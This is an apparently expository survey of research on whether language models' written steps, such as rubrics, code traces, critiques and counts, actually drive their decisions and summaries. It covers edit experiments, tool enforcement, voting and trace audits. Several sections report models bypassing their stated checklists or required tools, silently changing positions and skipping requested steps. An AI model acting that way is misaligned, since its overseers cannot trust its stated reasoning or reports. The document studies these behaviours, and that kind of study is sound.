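|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | A student's answer | A rubric of six to eight items, each true or false | The grade |
| Fact-checking | A claim with evidence | Yes-or-no answers to up to seven sub-questions | Supported or refuted |
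| Checking a table | A statement and a table | A formal query that tests the statement | True or false |
| Code traces | A short Python function and its input | The value of each variable, line by line | The function's output |

The model first reads X and writes its own M and Y. If its M contains a mistake, the researchers replace it with the right version, which they call a correction. If its M is right, they change it to imply a different decision, which they call a counterfactual edit. They then show the model X again, followed by the edited M as though the model had just written it, and stop the text at "Final grade" or its equivalent, so that the model only has to supply the decision.

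Let mᵢ and yᵢ be the model's own intermediate result and decision in case i, mᵢ* the edited version and yᵢ* the decision the model gives after seeing it. With N cases, and with 1(…) equal to 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, consistency before the edit is

F_before = (1/N) Σ 1(yᵢ = C(mᵢ)).

Consistency both before and after the edit is

F_both = (1/N) Σ 1(yᵢ = C(mᵢ) and yᵢ* = C(mᵢ*)).

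F_both cannot exceed F_before. A large gap between them means the model's decisions matched its own checklists but often stopped matching once somebody changed the checklist.

One chemistry question asks students why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The rubric has eight items, and the grade is the number marked true. For one student, Qwen3 8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one item to false, as if the student had not correctly explained how potential energy relates to ionisation energy. Under the rubric, the grade should then be 6, and the model answered 6, so this case counts towards both scores.

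For another student, the model gave a grade of 6 when only two items should have been true. It answered 2 when shown the corrected rubric. The model's first rubric has only four items marked true, but the paper describes it as supporting a 6 and presents the case as a successful correction. By the formulas, the case fails the test before the edit, so it can't count towards F_both even though the model followed the correction.

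### How often the answer followed the edit

On three of the four tasks, the average gap was about 18 to 23 percentage points. It was smaller for tables, mainly because many models' verdicts did not match their own queries in the first place. These are the scores of four of the models, with F_before on the left of each arrow and F_both on the right:

| Model | Chemistry grading | Fact-checking | Tables | Code traces |
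|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 92% → 68% | 84% → 65% | 29% → 21% | 48% → 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% → 75% | 85% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 66% → 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% → 64% | 81% → 59% | 47% → 35% | 60% → 43% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% → 70% | 45% → 10% | 66% → 56% | 74% → 16% |

The average gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it could arise without any model ignoring its checklist. Suppose a model always works from M but applies the rule correctly only with probability q, independently each time. It will be consistent before the edit with probability q and on both occasions with probability q², so the gap will be

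q − q² = q(1 − q).

In chemistry grading, average consistency before the edit was about 63%. With q = 0.63, the formula gives a gap of 23 points, more than the 18 the researchers found. Real errors probably recur on the same difficult cases, which would make the expected gap smaller, but ordinary slips could still account for much of the observed gap.

They can't account for the largest drops. The expression q(1 − q) never exceeds 25 points, and Qwen3 235B, the largest model in the study, fell by 58 points on code traces. The model probably went back to the function instead of following the edited trace, as a toy example from the paper illustrates. A function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so for an input of 3 the trace has *y* = 4 and the output is 8. If someone changes the trace to *y* = 7, the output should become 14, but a model that reads the function again will still answer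 8.

Qwen3 235B followed edited traces less often than any other model in the study. It gave the output that the new trace implied 17% of the time, compared with 35% for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. Somov and colleagues suggest that a model that is good at code can compute the output directly from the function without relying on the trace. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B followed edited traces most often, 47% of the time. In chemistry grading, where the grade comes from adding up the rubric, larger models tended to have smaller gaps.

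The models' accuracy without a checklist fits this explanation. In fact-checking, they averaged 82% without a checklist, so they hardly needed one, and only about 60% when they had to fill one in. In chemistry grading, they scored 27% without a rubric and 28% with one. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but Lanham and colleagues similarly found that models relied least on written reasoning where they could answer without it.

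Most models also followed counterfactual edits more reliably than corrections, particularly in chemistry grading and tables. An editor who relabels three sarcastic film reviews is making corrections, so the model may be less likely to follow them. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because corrections occur only where the model filled in M wrongly, and these cases are probably harder. The input also still contains whatever misled the model the first time.

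### Telling models to follow the edit, and training them to

Because the standard prompt contained no warning that someone might alter the checklist, Somov and colleagues tried two stronger versions. In one, they told the model that somebody might have edited the checklist and that the checklist should take priority over the original input. In the other, they called the checklist "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and said that only compliance with it mattered.

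Averaged over the 12 models, the strongest wording raised F_both only from 46% to 48% in chemistry grading and from 46% to 51% in fact-checking. Some individual models changed much more, and in both directions. In fact-checking, Qwen3 32B rose from 50% to 76% and Llama 3.1 70B from 59% to 75%, while Qwen3 8B fell from 31% to 21%. On code traces, Qwen3 235B stayed at about 15% with every wording. The paper's conclusion that stronger instructions bring limited gains is fair as an average, but a developer who uses one of the larger models might well find such instructions worth trying.

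Under the strongest wording, Qwen3 235B's accuracy on fact-checking fell from 40% to zero, which is probably an artefact. Guessing between "supported" and "refuted" would score far higher, so the software likely could not find a verdict in the model's output. The same problem may have lowered the model's fact-checking scores in the table above.

The researchers also trained two models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to produce the preferred one. The preferred response followed the edited checklist, and the other kept the original decision. For Qwen3 8B, F_both rose from 52% to 73% in chemistry grading and from 30% to 37% on code traces. In fact-checking, the same training made the model more accurate (from 63% to 92%) and more consistent with its own checklists (F_before rose from 72% to 93%), but no easier to steer by editing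 them (F_both went from 31% to 29%). Llama 3.1 8B gained 12 points on code traces, though results varied widely between training runs, and 3 points or less on the other tasks.

### Three readings of the tool result

The most striking change came from having a tool apply the rule C instead of the model. The model still filled in the checklist, but the tool then applied the rule exactly, and its result counted as the model's decision. The gap shrank to less than 3 points for most combinations of model and task. For Qwen3 8B in fact-checking, it fell from 63 points to 3 or less, although the paper's main results give a starting gap of 41. The exceptions were small models, such as Gemma 2 2B, which still had a gap of 26 points in chemistry grading.

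The models may have been trying to follow the checklist but failed to work out what it implied. Somov and colleagues favour this as the general explanation. It is plausible for small models adding up a rubric. There is also reason to take it seriously for fact-checking, because the published instructions tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't specify how to combine a mixture of yes and no answers. The model has to infer the rule from worked examples, whereas the tool has it built in.

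Another reading is that the models had been bypassing the checklist and the tool stopped them from doing so. The paper adopts this reading for code traces, where Qwen3 models had the largest gaps and recovered the most. The accuracy figures also support it. If the models had only been getting the last calculation wrong, handing it to exact software should have made them more accurate. Instead, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on tables, from 59% to 50% in fact-checking and from 40% to 30% on code traces, and rose by one point in chemistry grading. Models that had been reaching right answers despite errors in M would lose accuracy this way, because the tool turns every error in M into an error in Y. Badly formed tool calls may also have lowered accuracy.

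The gap may also be small because the tool version requires much less of the model, which only has to copy out a list it has just seen. On this reading, a small gap shows that the model can copy, but not how it would weigh the same list when making the decision itself.

These readings are compatible, and different ones probably apply to different tasks. Testing the model on the edited M with and without X would help to separate the first two. If the model applies the rule correctly only when X is absent, then it can do the calculation, and seeing X causes the error.

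A developer who only wants decisions to follow edits may not care why they do, since the tool makes them follow. In the film pipeline, code that counts the labels will always report 9 to 11 after an editor relabels three reviews. But no fixed rule turns that count into a paragraph, so the model still has to write it, and the model still has access to the reviews.

### When the edit is wrong

A counterfactual edit is false by design. The Python function really does return 8, so a model that answers 8 after reading *y* = 7 has answered the question correctly. Whether ignoring the edit is a fault depends on why M changed. A doctor who overrides an item on a diagnostic checklist may know something that is not in the patient's file, and needs the model's decision to reflect the change. If an earlier call in a prompt chain has garbled the checklist, the user is better off with a model that notices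 the error. The standard prompt gave the models no way to tell which situation applied.

This defence doesn't cover corrections, where the edited version is the true one, and models followed those less often. Even where the defence excuses a model's answer, the model should still say that it disbelieves the checklist. The models in these experiments had no chance to do so, because the prompt ended at the point where the grade belonged.

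*RFEval* gives models that opportunity by planting a flawed argument at the start of their reasoning and letting them continue. Its consistency test allows a model either to follow the argument to its flawed conclusion or to reject it and identify the flaw. A model fails if it changes position without explanation, which the paper calls a silent correction. Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful, mostly because the models failed this test after the flawed argument was planted. Without a planted argument, the models contradicted their own reasoning much less. Qwen3-32B was consistent in 99% of its ordinary outputs, but only 73% of its results counted as faithful.

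However, the overall score is stricter than the consistency test because it also requires the model's final reasoning or answer to differ from what it was without the planted argument. Under this formula, a model that spots the error, explains it and returns to its original answer does not count as faithful, so the 49.7% may include some cases where the model did exactly what it should.

Somov and colleagues tested no closed models and switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, so their results don't show how current reasoning models would respond. Reasoning could raise or lower the scores, because it could help a model apply the rule properly but also help it detect that the checklist contradicts the input.

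Closed models are hard to test because providers generally don't let outsiders write into a model's reasoning. *RFEval* instead placed the flawed argument in an earlier turn of the conversation, using mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 13.3%. The difference is less dramatic than it looks, because GPT-5.1 often mistook the argument for the user's work and criticised it.

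### A task where the steps do carry the answer

A model's written steps can determine its answer quite reliably when it has no easy way to reach the answer without them. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small Qwen3 models lists of invented facts about made-up words, and questions that required two to six lookups, each starting from the result of the one before. They changed the word that the model had written at one step to another word from the list, let it continue, and checked whether it reached the answer that the new word implied. Qwen3 4B did so 88.2% of the time.

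The same model did much worse on the four tasks above, which two differences between the tasks may explain. In the lookup task, the model wrote the remaining steps after the edit, whereas in the earlier experiments it had to give its decision immediately. To bypass the written lookups, the model would also have had to do them all silently, which is harder than judging a claim from the evidence provided. The lookup study also included only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, which probably contributed to the gap.

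Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while leaving the text itself unchanged. At the tokens where the model had written the step, they substituted activations from a run in which the step named the other word. The answer changed to the predicted one 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they substituted activations at random positions. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the original answer depended on the step, because a model can reread an edited transcript and react to it.

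Some of the 11-point difference may come from the method. Replacing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt should change the answer every time, but it changed only 83% of answers. The text edit is the relevant test for someone who wants to know whether editing the labels will change a summary, because it makes the same kind of change. The internal test matters more to an auditor who wants to know what produced the original output. It also showed a weakness in the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, whose rate fell from 68% on two-step questions to 30% on six-step ones.

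### Drafts, critiques and revised summaries

The evidence on summarising is less direct, because no fixed rule determines how a summary should change when its critique changes. In early work, Sun and colleagues compared a single stepwise prompt with a chain of three prompts. They used 100 BBC news articles, each with a specific request for the summary to meet. A GPT-4 judge compared the refined summaries with a baseline, the first drafts from GPT-4's own chain.

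| GPT-4's refined summaries | One prompt | Three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the baseline overall | 53 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| Better at including essential information | 42 | 57 |
| Worse at leaving out irrelevant information | 31 | 42 |
| Average length (baseline: 113 words) | 146 words | 174 words |

Two postgraduate students compared 30 pairs of the refined GPT-4 summaries. They preferred the chain's version in 14 pairs and the stepwise version in 8, with 8 ties.

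Sun and colleagues suggest that the stepwise prompt produces simulated refinement, in which errors are planted in the draft for later correction. This fits GPT-4 poorly because its stepwise drafts were no worse than the chain's. Length is a simpler explanation for the GPT-4 results. The chain's summaries were 28 words longer than the stepwise ones, and their scores look like those of a longer text, with fewer omissions and more padding. The chain's three separate calls may leave more room for each piece of writing than the stepwise prompt's single long output.

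GPT-3.5 wrote better critiques with the stepwise prompt than with the chain, but its final summaries were worse. The stepwise revision seems to have made little use of the critique. The drafts beat the baseline 10 times out of 100 and the refined versions 12 times, whereas with the chain, wins rose from 12 to 21. Length does not explain the worse summaries, and the stepwise average hardly changed in revision, from 87 words to 86. A model that ignores its own critique would produce this pattern without planting errors in its drafts. The high critique scores don't require planted errors either, because a weak draft has more faults for a critic to find.

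Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tried a similar procedure with much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each of five models drafted a summary, then received the source and the draft with instructions to find inaccuracies, omissions and unjustified statements and write a revised version. Readers compared the results with human summaries of 120 documents. The scores are the human summaries' win rates, so a lower number is better for the models:

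| Human summaries' win rate | Direct summary | Listing key claims first | Draft, then self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 71% | 66% | 69% |
| Faithfulness to the source | 68% | 65% | 64% |
| Coherence | 42% | 42% | 44% |
| Conciseness | 49% | 54% | 56% |

Self-correction therefore made the models' summaries slightly more faithful and informative relative to the human ones, and less concise. The fall in the human win rate on informativeness is evidence against the paper's suggestion that revision may have reduced coverage by dropping uncertain content, since lower coverage should have raised that rate. With 120 documents, differences of 2 to 4 points may be chance. Listing the key claims before writing helped about as much as revising afterwards. Because the model criticised and revised each summary in a single call, the experiment can't show whether the revisions depended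 on the criticisms or whether a second attempt with the source in view would have done as well.

Finding that out requires holding the draft constant and varying the critique. *RefineBench* (2025) comes close by giving models only half of the items on a checklist of faults. The models fixed the faults they were told about and struggled with the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the full marking criteria, its score rose from 29.5% to 75.8% over repeated revisions, but without them it reached only 31.3%. The content of the feedback therefore affected those revisions.

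To rule out poor feedback as a cause of failure, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, set requirements that software can check, such as an exact word count, and had the software report every remaining violation after each attempt. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements 99.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5 99.0%, but Qwen3 1.7B only 17.4%. The quality of the first drafts did not explain the differences between models, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three other small models when all started from identical drafts. These requirements are an easy case in one respect, because nothing in the input contradicts a request for 12 more words.

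In a further test, Jiang and colleagues kept each draft the same, varied the number of words they asked the model to add or remove, and recorded how many it actually added or removed. Gemma 2 9B's changes stayed fairly close to the request in both directions. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every request they tried between removing 10 words and adding 20. A developer could test the film pipeline in the same way by keeping the 20 reviews the same, varying the count over its whole range, and recording how much the tone changes.

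## Whether controlling the steps from outside makes the process reliable

If a model skips steps when the whole procedure is in its prompt, a developer can let software decide the order instead. Schabert and Peters tested how much this helps by running the same office procedures both with the whole procedure in the prompt and with their server releasing one step at a time.

The tasks came from SOP-Bench, a benchmark of more than 2,000 tasks built around standard operating procedures written by human experts for jobs such as classifying dangerous goods and sorting customer complaints. Each task has simulated tools and a known correct answer. The experiment consisted of 15,475 trials in 13 business domains, using four open-weight models: Kimi K2.5, GLM 5, DeepSeek V3.2 and the much smaller Ministral 3 8B. The main figures leave out one domain because its procedure has too many branches for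 the compliance measure to work.

### Counting only the answers that used the tools

Let N be the set of tools that a task calls for and C the set of tools that the model called. Coverage is

|C ∩ N| / |N|,

and a run counts as adherent if its coverage is at least one half. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that are both correct and adherent. A lucky guess that used none of the tools therefore raises ordinary accuracy but not grounded accuracy. In this table, the figure for the whole procedure in the prompt is on the left of each arrow and the figure for one step at a time is on the right:

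| Model | Adherent runs | Grounded accuracy | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Ministral's grounded accuracy rose most, but the rise in its ordinary accuracy could be due to chance. About two-thirds of its grounded gain came from turning shortcut answers into answers backed by tool calls. The three larger models became slightly less accurate overall. The server also made each run two to three times as expensive, because it sent the growing conversation to the model again at every step.

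Shortcuts fell most in the domain that imitates checks on business customers, from between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers to between 0% and 8%. However, the number of correct answers fell too. Out of 90 tasks, Kimi's correct answers fell from 71 to 54, although those reached with the checks rose from 37 to 54. DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 73 to 35, and those reached with the checks fell from 37 to 35. An auditor could have used DeepSeek's tool logs to discard the unchecked answers and kept 37 correct ones without the server, two more than with it.

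Results also varied with the structure of the procedure. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy rose by 40 points in spoofed-traffic detection, where the models had often ignored the written procedure. It fell by 22 points in video classification, where the procedure branches and a model that sees only the current step can't see where each branch leads.

The server made the larger models more predictable. On dangerous goods, GLM 5 went from six sequences of tool calls to one. Ministral used more sequences than before, even though it followed the procedure more often. The server set the order of the instructions, but the model still chose which tools to call within each step.

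### What the adherence figures leave out

A run can count as adherent even if it leaves out half the expected tools and calls the rest in the wrong order or with the wrong inputs. Under a stricter rule that requires every expected tool, two models scored lower instead of higher, with GLM 5 falling from 87% to 84% and Kimi from 89% to 83%.

The stricter rule isn't clearly better, because some procedures let a run stop early or take a branch that doesn't need every tool. SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each task requires. Schabert and Peters tried to work out these lists from correct runs, but lists based on one method's runs made the other method look worse. Whether the server improved adherence for the more capable models therefore depends on how adherence is defined, while Ministral's improvement held under every definition they tried.

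Other features of the experiment could favour the server. During pilot runs, the researchers used its step-by-step records to correct mistakes in the written procedures, using the same tasks they later used for the evaluation. The server's instructions also included extra advice, such as treating an empty tool result as a success. The comparison can't separate the effect of enforcing the order from the effects of this advice and of showing the model less text at a time.

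Enforcement also makes a model carry out a faulty procedure more consistently. The researchers excluded a 14th domain, warehouse inspection, because its barcode tool decided whether two codes matched by checking whether the order number was even. The tool's results differed from the official answers in 62 of 150 cases. With the whole procedure in its prompt, DeepSeek ignored the tool, read the answer from the input data and scored 57%. When it was given one step at a time, it followed the instructions and scored 45%.

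But a record of each step makes such faults easier to find. In the customer-service pilot, the records showed that one step checked whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether it was already resolved. Swapping the two checks helped cut the server's disadvantage in that domain from 14 points to 4.

### A more precise procedure can be easier to bypass

Before the main experiment, Schabert and Peters tested whether better instructions would be enough. They rewrote the procedures to name the exact tool for each step, state the thresholds for each decision and cover unusual cases. They also used words such as MUST and MAY in the fixed senses that internet standards give them. These are DeepSeek's results in 12 domains:

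| Version of the procedure | Accuracy | Grounded accuracy | Correct answers that bypassed the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, in the prompt | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.3% |
| Precise wording, in the prompt | 82.6% | 78.4% | 5.1% |
| Precise wording, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% | 0.2% |

Precise wording raised grounded accuracy by 18 points, so most of the improvement was real. But the share of correct answers that bypassed the tools also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%, probably because a detailed rule gives the model enough information to guess the result. If a developer tells the film pipeline to write a favourable summary whenever more than 55% of the reviews are positive, the model can often guess whether a film passes that threshold without labelling any reviews. Clearer instructions are still worth writing, but developers can't infer from a rise in accuracy that the model is following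 them more closely.

### Voting on every small step

Controlling the order of steps doesn't stop the model from making mistakes within a step, and small error rates add up over a long procedure. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by making every step tiny and having the model answer it several times. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In Apple's experiments, reasoning models had a high success rate only up to five or six disks.

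The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call contained the strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which software passed to the next call. No call contained the rest of the history, so each move depended on the position that the previous steps had produced.

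For each move, the software collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. In the worst case, all the wrong answers are identical. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

and the chance of getting s steps right is this number raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

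| Accuracy of a single answer | Success with no voting | Success with a lead of 3 | Lead needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 0% | 99.9% | 3 |
| 99% | about 0% | 34% | 4 |
| 90% | about 0% | about 0% | 8 |
| 60% | about 0% | about 0% | 42 |
| 50% | about 0% | about 0% | no lead is enough |

The lead in votes that an answer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. Asking the model for many moves at once and voting on the whole batch quickly becomes impractical, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

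The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely. The model made more mistakes when it wrote a long answer or used the wrong format, so the software discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the format. When the software instead allowed longer answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce. Even in the successful run, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

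### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces this to less than 2%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) also gave the model the strategy and asked for one move per call, using the puzzle where red and blue checkers swap sides. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few hard ones the model was wrong more than half the time. The models could usually choose the right move but wrote down the resulting board incorrectly. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long row of them, while o4-mini tended to leave out a red one.

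Their remedy, which they call lookahead, first collects several independent answers for a step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The software discards any plan that contradicts the moves already made. It then takes a vote among the plans on the disputed move. A move that the model gets wrong when it comes first may come out right as the second move of a plan. These are GPT-5.2's success rates:

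| Checkers on each side | Moves needed | Voting on single moves | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Success with ordinary voting rises and falls as the puzzle grows, so length can't be the main problem. Success depends on whether the puzzle contains a step that the model consistently gets wrong. The same voting scheme worked for a million moves of one puzzle but failed on fewer than 200 moves of another.

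Lookahead accepts a wrong answer if every sample agrees on it. At 17 checkers, this would have happened so often that the researchers raised the number of initial answers from 17 to 70. Each solution then used about 44 million tokens, compared with 2 million for ordinary voting.

A developer could use voting for the film labels, since each has only two possible values. Voting would help with a review that the model labels correctly four times out of five, but not with sarcasm that it misreads nearly every time or a famous critic's name that biases every vote in the same direction. Lookahead would help little here because one label doesn't constrain the next. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models have trouble with largely different steps, so taking votes from several models might help more.

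The summary itself is harder to vote on. Both puzzle systems count two answers as the same only if they match exactly, and two good paragraphs about a film almost never do. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but then the result would also depend on that model's mistakes.

### Combining the opinions outside the model

Even if a summary can't be chosen by vote, software can decide the verdict before the model writes the summary. Somov and colleagues found that decisions followed edited checklists much more closely when a tool applied the rule. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, using 914 films from Rotten Tomatoes with an average of 94 reviews each.

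Their pipeline starts with a model that reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked seven aspects of the film, such as the plot, the visuals and its overall success. Software then searches for the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the critics as a group. If ω is a possible set of verdicts and Kᵢ is the set of opinions from critic i, it minimises a total distance that combines

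d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ),

where d measures how far the verdicts differ from one critic's opinions. A model turns each resulting verdict into a sentence, and a final call combines the sentences into a paragraph. Neither of these calls receives the reviews, so the model can't work out a different verdict from them.

Aghaebe and colleagues compared this with giving a model all the reviews and asking it to merge them into one summary. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of ten. In the table, the score for merging by the model is on the left and the score for merging by software is on the right:

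| Model writing the summary | Showing where critics disagree | Support from the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 → 6.42 | 2.16 → 7.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 → 6.79 | 4.96 → 8.31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 → 6.63 | 8.19 → 8.17 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 → 6.71 | 8.73 → 8.20 |

The Llama models improved greatly, while the Qwen models changed little. GPT-5's score for showing disagreement apparently fell from 6.66 to 5.13. Some of the Llama models' gain has little to do with weighing opinions. In one example, both responded to the full set of reviews with programming instructions or code instead of a summary. The software version gave them a much shorter and simpler input.

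The pipeline also represents disagreement poorly. Suppose 12 critics praise the visuals and 8 criticise them. A positive verdict conflicts with 8 critics and a negative one with 12, so the pipeline chooses the positive verdict. If the total distance is a plain sum and no rule links the aspects, this procedure is the same as taking the majority view on each aspect, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative to majority voting. Their published prompt then gives the model only a 1 or a 0 for each aspect, so a 12 to 8 split is represented in the same way as a unanimous verdict.

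The contrasts in the summaries are often between aspects of the film, such as good acting and a weak script. The judge may have given credit for these even though they don't show that critics disagreed. The summaries also lose detail. For the drama *The Words*, GPT-5's summary from the full reviews mentioned literary plagiarism and Jeremy Irons's performance, while its summary from the merged verdicts could have described many films. A better film pipeline would pass on the counts instead of a 1 or a 0 and add the critics' specific points separately.

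### Asking the model to count, or telling it the count

A simpler option is to keep everything in one prompt and ask the model to count before it writes. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, did this with sets of eight product reviews and sets of 30 political tweets. In their prompt, they ask the model how many of the reviews are positive and how many are negative, then ask for a balanced summary that reflects those frequencies. They tested it on sets with an even split and on sets with a 75% majority either way.

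One of their measures is the gap between the mix of opinions in the summary and the mix in the source, so lower is better. The following results are for product reviews. Both versions of the prompt told the model to think step by step, and only the second, on the right, asked it to count:

| Model | Even split | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
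| GPT-4o | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.41 → 0.46 |

Counting helped the GPT models a little and made the smaller Llama model worse. The larger Llama model did worse on mostly negative reviews by this measure but better by another. For every model, the gap on mostly negative reviews remained far larger than any reduction from counting.

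One reason is that a model can ignore the request. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the larger Llama model began by stating that four of the eight reviews were positive and four negative. The smaller one went straight to saying that the reviews were mixed. It had skipped the counting step, or at least not written it down.

The researchers also tried a prompt that stated the true counts, and this gave the fairest summaries on both measures they examined most closely. Developers usually don't know the true counts, but they can have a model label the reviews, count the labels in code and put the result in the final prompt. Any labelling errors would carry over into the count. The experiment suggests that supplying the counts works better than asking the model for them, although nobody has compared supplying them with the method that keeps the reviews out of the final call.

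### Checking the record afterwards

A developer who can't enforce every step can check the trace after each run. This requires knowing which steps applied to that input, information that SOP-Bench lacks. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) turns a written procedure into a graph of obligations and their dependencies. For each query, it keeps only the obligations that apply. If a customer reports an outage, for example, it drops the steps for customers without one but keeps the identity check that must come first. It then builds a second graph of what the pipeline did and matches the two.

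To test the method, they took ten procedures from domains that also appear in SOP-Bench and wrote out correct runs for 20 queries on each. From each of these 200 runs they made six faulty copies, which gave 1,400 cases in total. Each copy had one of the following faults:

- a missing step
- a wrong branch
- two steps in the wrong order
- an unnecessary extra action
- a breach of a general rule, such as one about privacy
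- a final output in the wrong form

Singh and colleagues first asked four language models to judge the cases directly. On average, judges that saw only the final response correctly classified 49.5% of cases as faulty or clean. Seeing the trace raised this to 57.0%. The judges nearly always classified clean runs correctly, but those with the trace caught about 51% of faulty runs. A judge that called every run faulty would have classified 86% of cases correctly, because six in seven were faulty.

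The best judge, GPT-5.4, caught 71% of the faults. It identified every wrong branch and 193 of 200 extra actions, but only 50 of 200 missing steps and 14 of 200 ordering errors. Giving it the graph of expected steps didn't help, as it then found 43 missing steps and 15 ordering errors. An auditor would therefore learn little about whether a pipeline skipped a check by asking a model to read the trace.

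With hand-checked graphs of both the expected and the actual steps, ContractEval detected and correctly classified all 1,200 faults and passed all 200 clean runs. The researchers had removed a known step from a known graph, and the software compared the result with a graph that still contained the step. It was also given a list of which entries in the two graphs corresponded. The test is a check that the scoring works as intended, but it doesn't show how well ContractEval would interpret the trace of a real pipeline.

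In a harder test, a language model built the graph of what happened from the text of the run. Every version still caught all the faults, though GPT-4o put more than half of the extra actions in the wrong category. False alarms became the main problem. GPT-4o raised none, but GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of the clean runs and Qwen2.5-7B flagged 39.5%. If 30 runs in every 1,000 skip a check, a system with GPT-5.4's error rates would flag those 30 and about 121 clean runs.

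In that test, people had checked the graphs of expected steps. When models had to convert a whole written procedure into a graph by themselves, GPT-5.4 recovered 55% of the obligations and 31% of the dependencies. For now, then, someone who knows the procedure has to write or correct the list of obligations.

In the film pipeline, ordinary code can confirm that the trace contains 20 labels and that the count matches them, so a model or a person only has to judge the tone of the summary. An audit of the trace can't show whether the tone came from the count. Testing that still requires an experiment in which the count is edited.

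## Whether summaries change as their sources change

Editing the count tests one step of the film pipeline. People who read only the summaries depend on every step from reviews to summary, and researchers test those steps together by editing the reviews. A summariser is too sensitive if shuffling the reviews changes the summary's tone, and not sensitive enough if the tone stays the same when researchers remove most of the favourable reviews. DeYoung and colleagues tested for both faults in 2023 and found both, even in the best models they tried.

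### The tone a summary should have

Their main dataset covered 9,095 films from Rotten Tomatoes. The site's staff write a short summary of the critics' verdict on each film, and the site publishes the share of critics who liked it. A second dataset contained about 2,600 reviews of medical evidence from Cochrane, a non-profit that pools the results of separate clinical trials.

In both collections, a summary should reflect a weighted average of its inputs. If film i has nᵢ reviews, zᵢⱼ is the opinion in review j and αᵢⱼ is the weight of that review, the target is

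zᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σ αᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ.

For films, z is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and every review has a weight of 1. The target is therefore the share of reviews that are positive. For trials, z is the measured effect of the treatment, and more precise trials get more weight.

The prompts gave GPT-4 the film's title and the reviews, and asked for an opinionated summary in its own words. They didn't tell it to count opinions. The experiment therefore tests whether the summary's tone follows the balance of opinion without that instruction, and a bad result doesn't mean that the model disobeyed.

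The measurement model for films was a small language model trained to score the tone of film criticism. A straight line based on the positive share accounted for 70% of the variation in its scores for the staff's own summaries (an R² of 0.70). The R² was 0.81 for GPT-4's summaries and 0.61 for those of Flan-T5-XL, the best of the smaller summarisers. GPT-4's higher R² does not necessarily mean that it judged the balance better than the staff did, because its summaries averaged 133 tokens and theirs averaged 31, which gave the measurement model more text to score.

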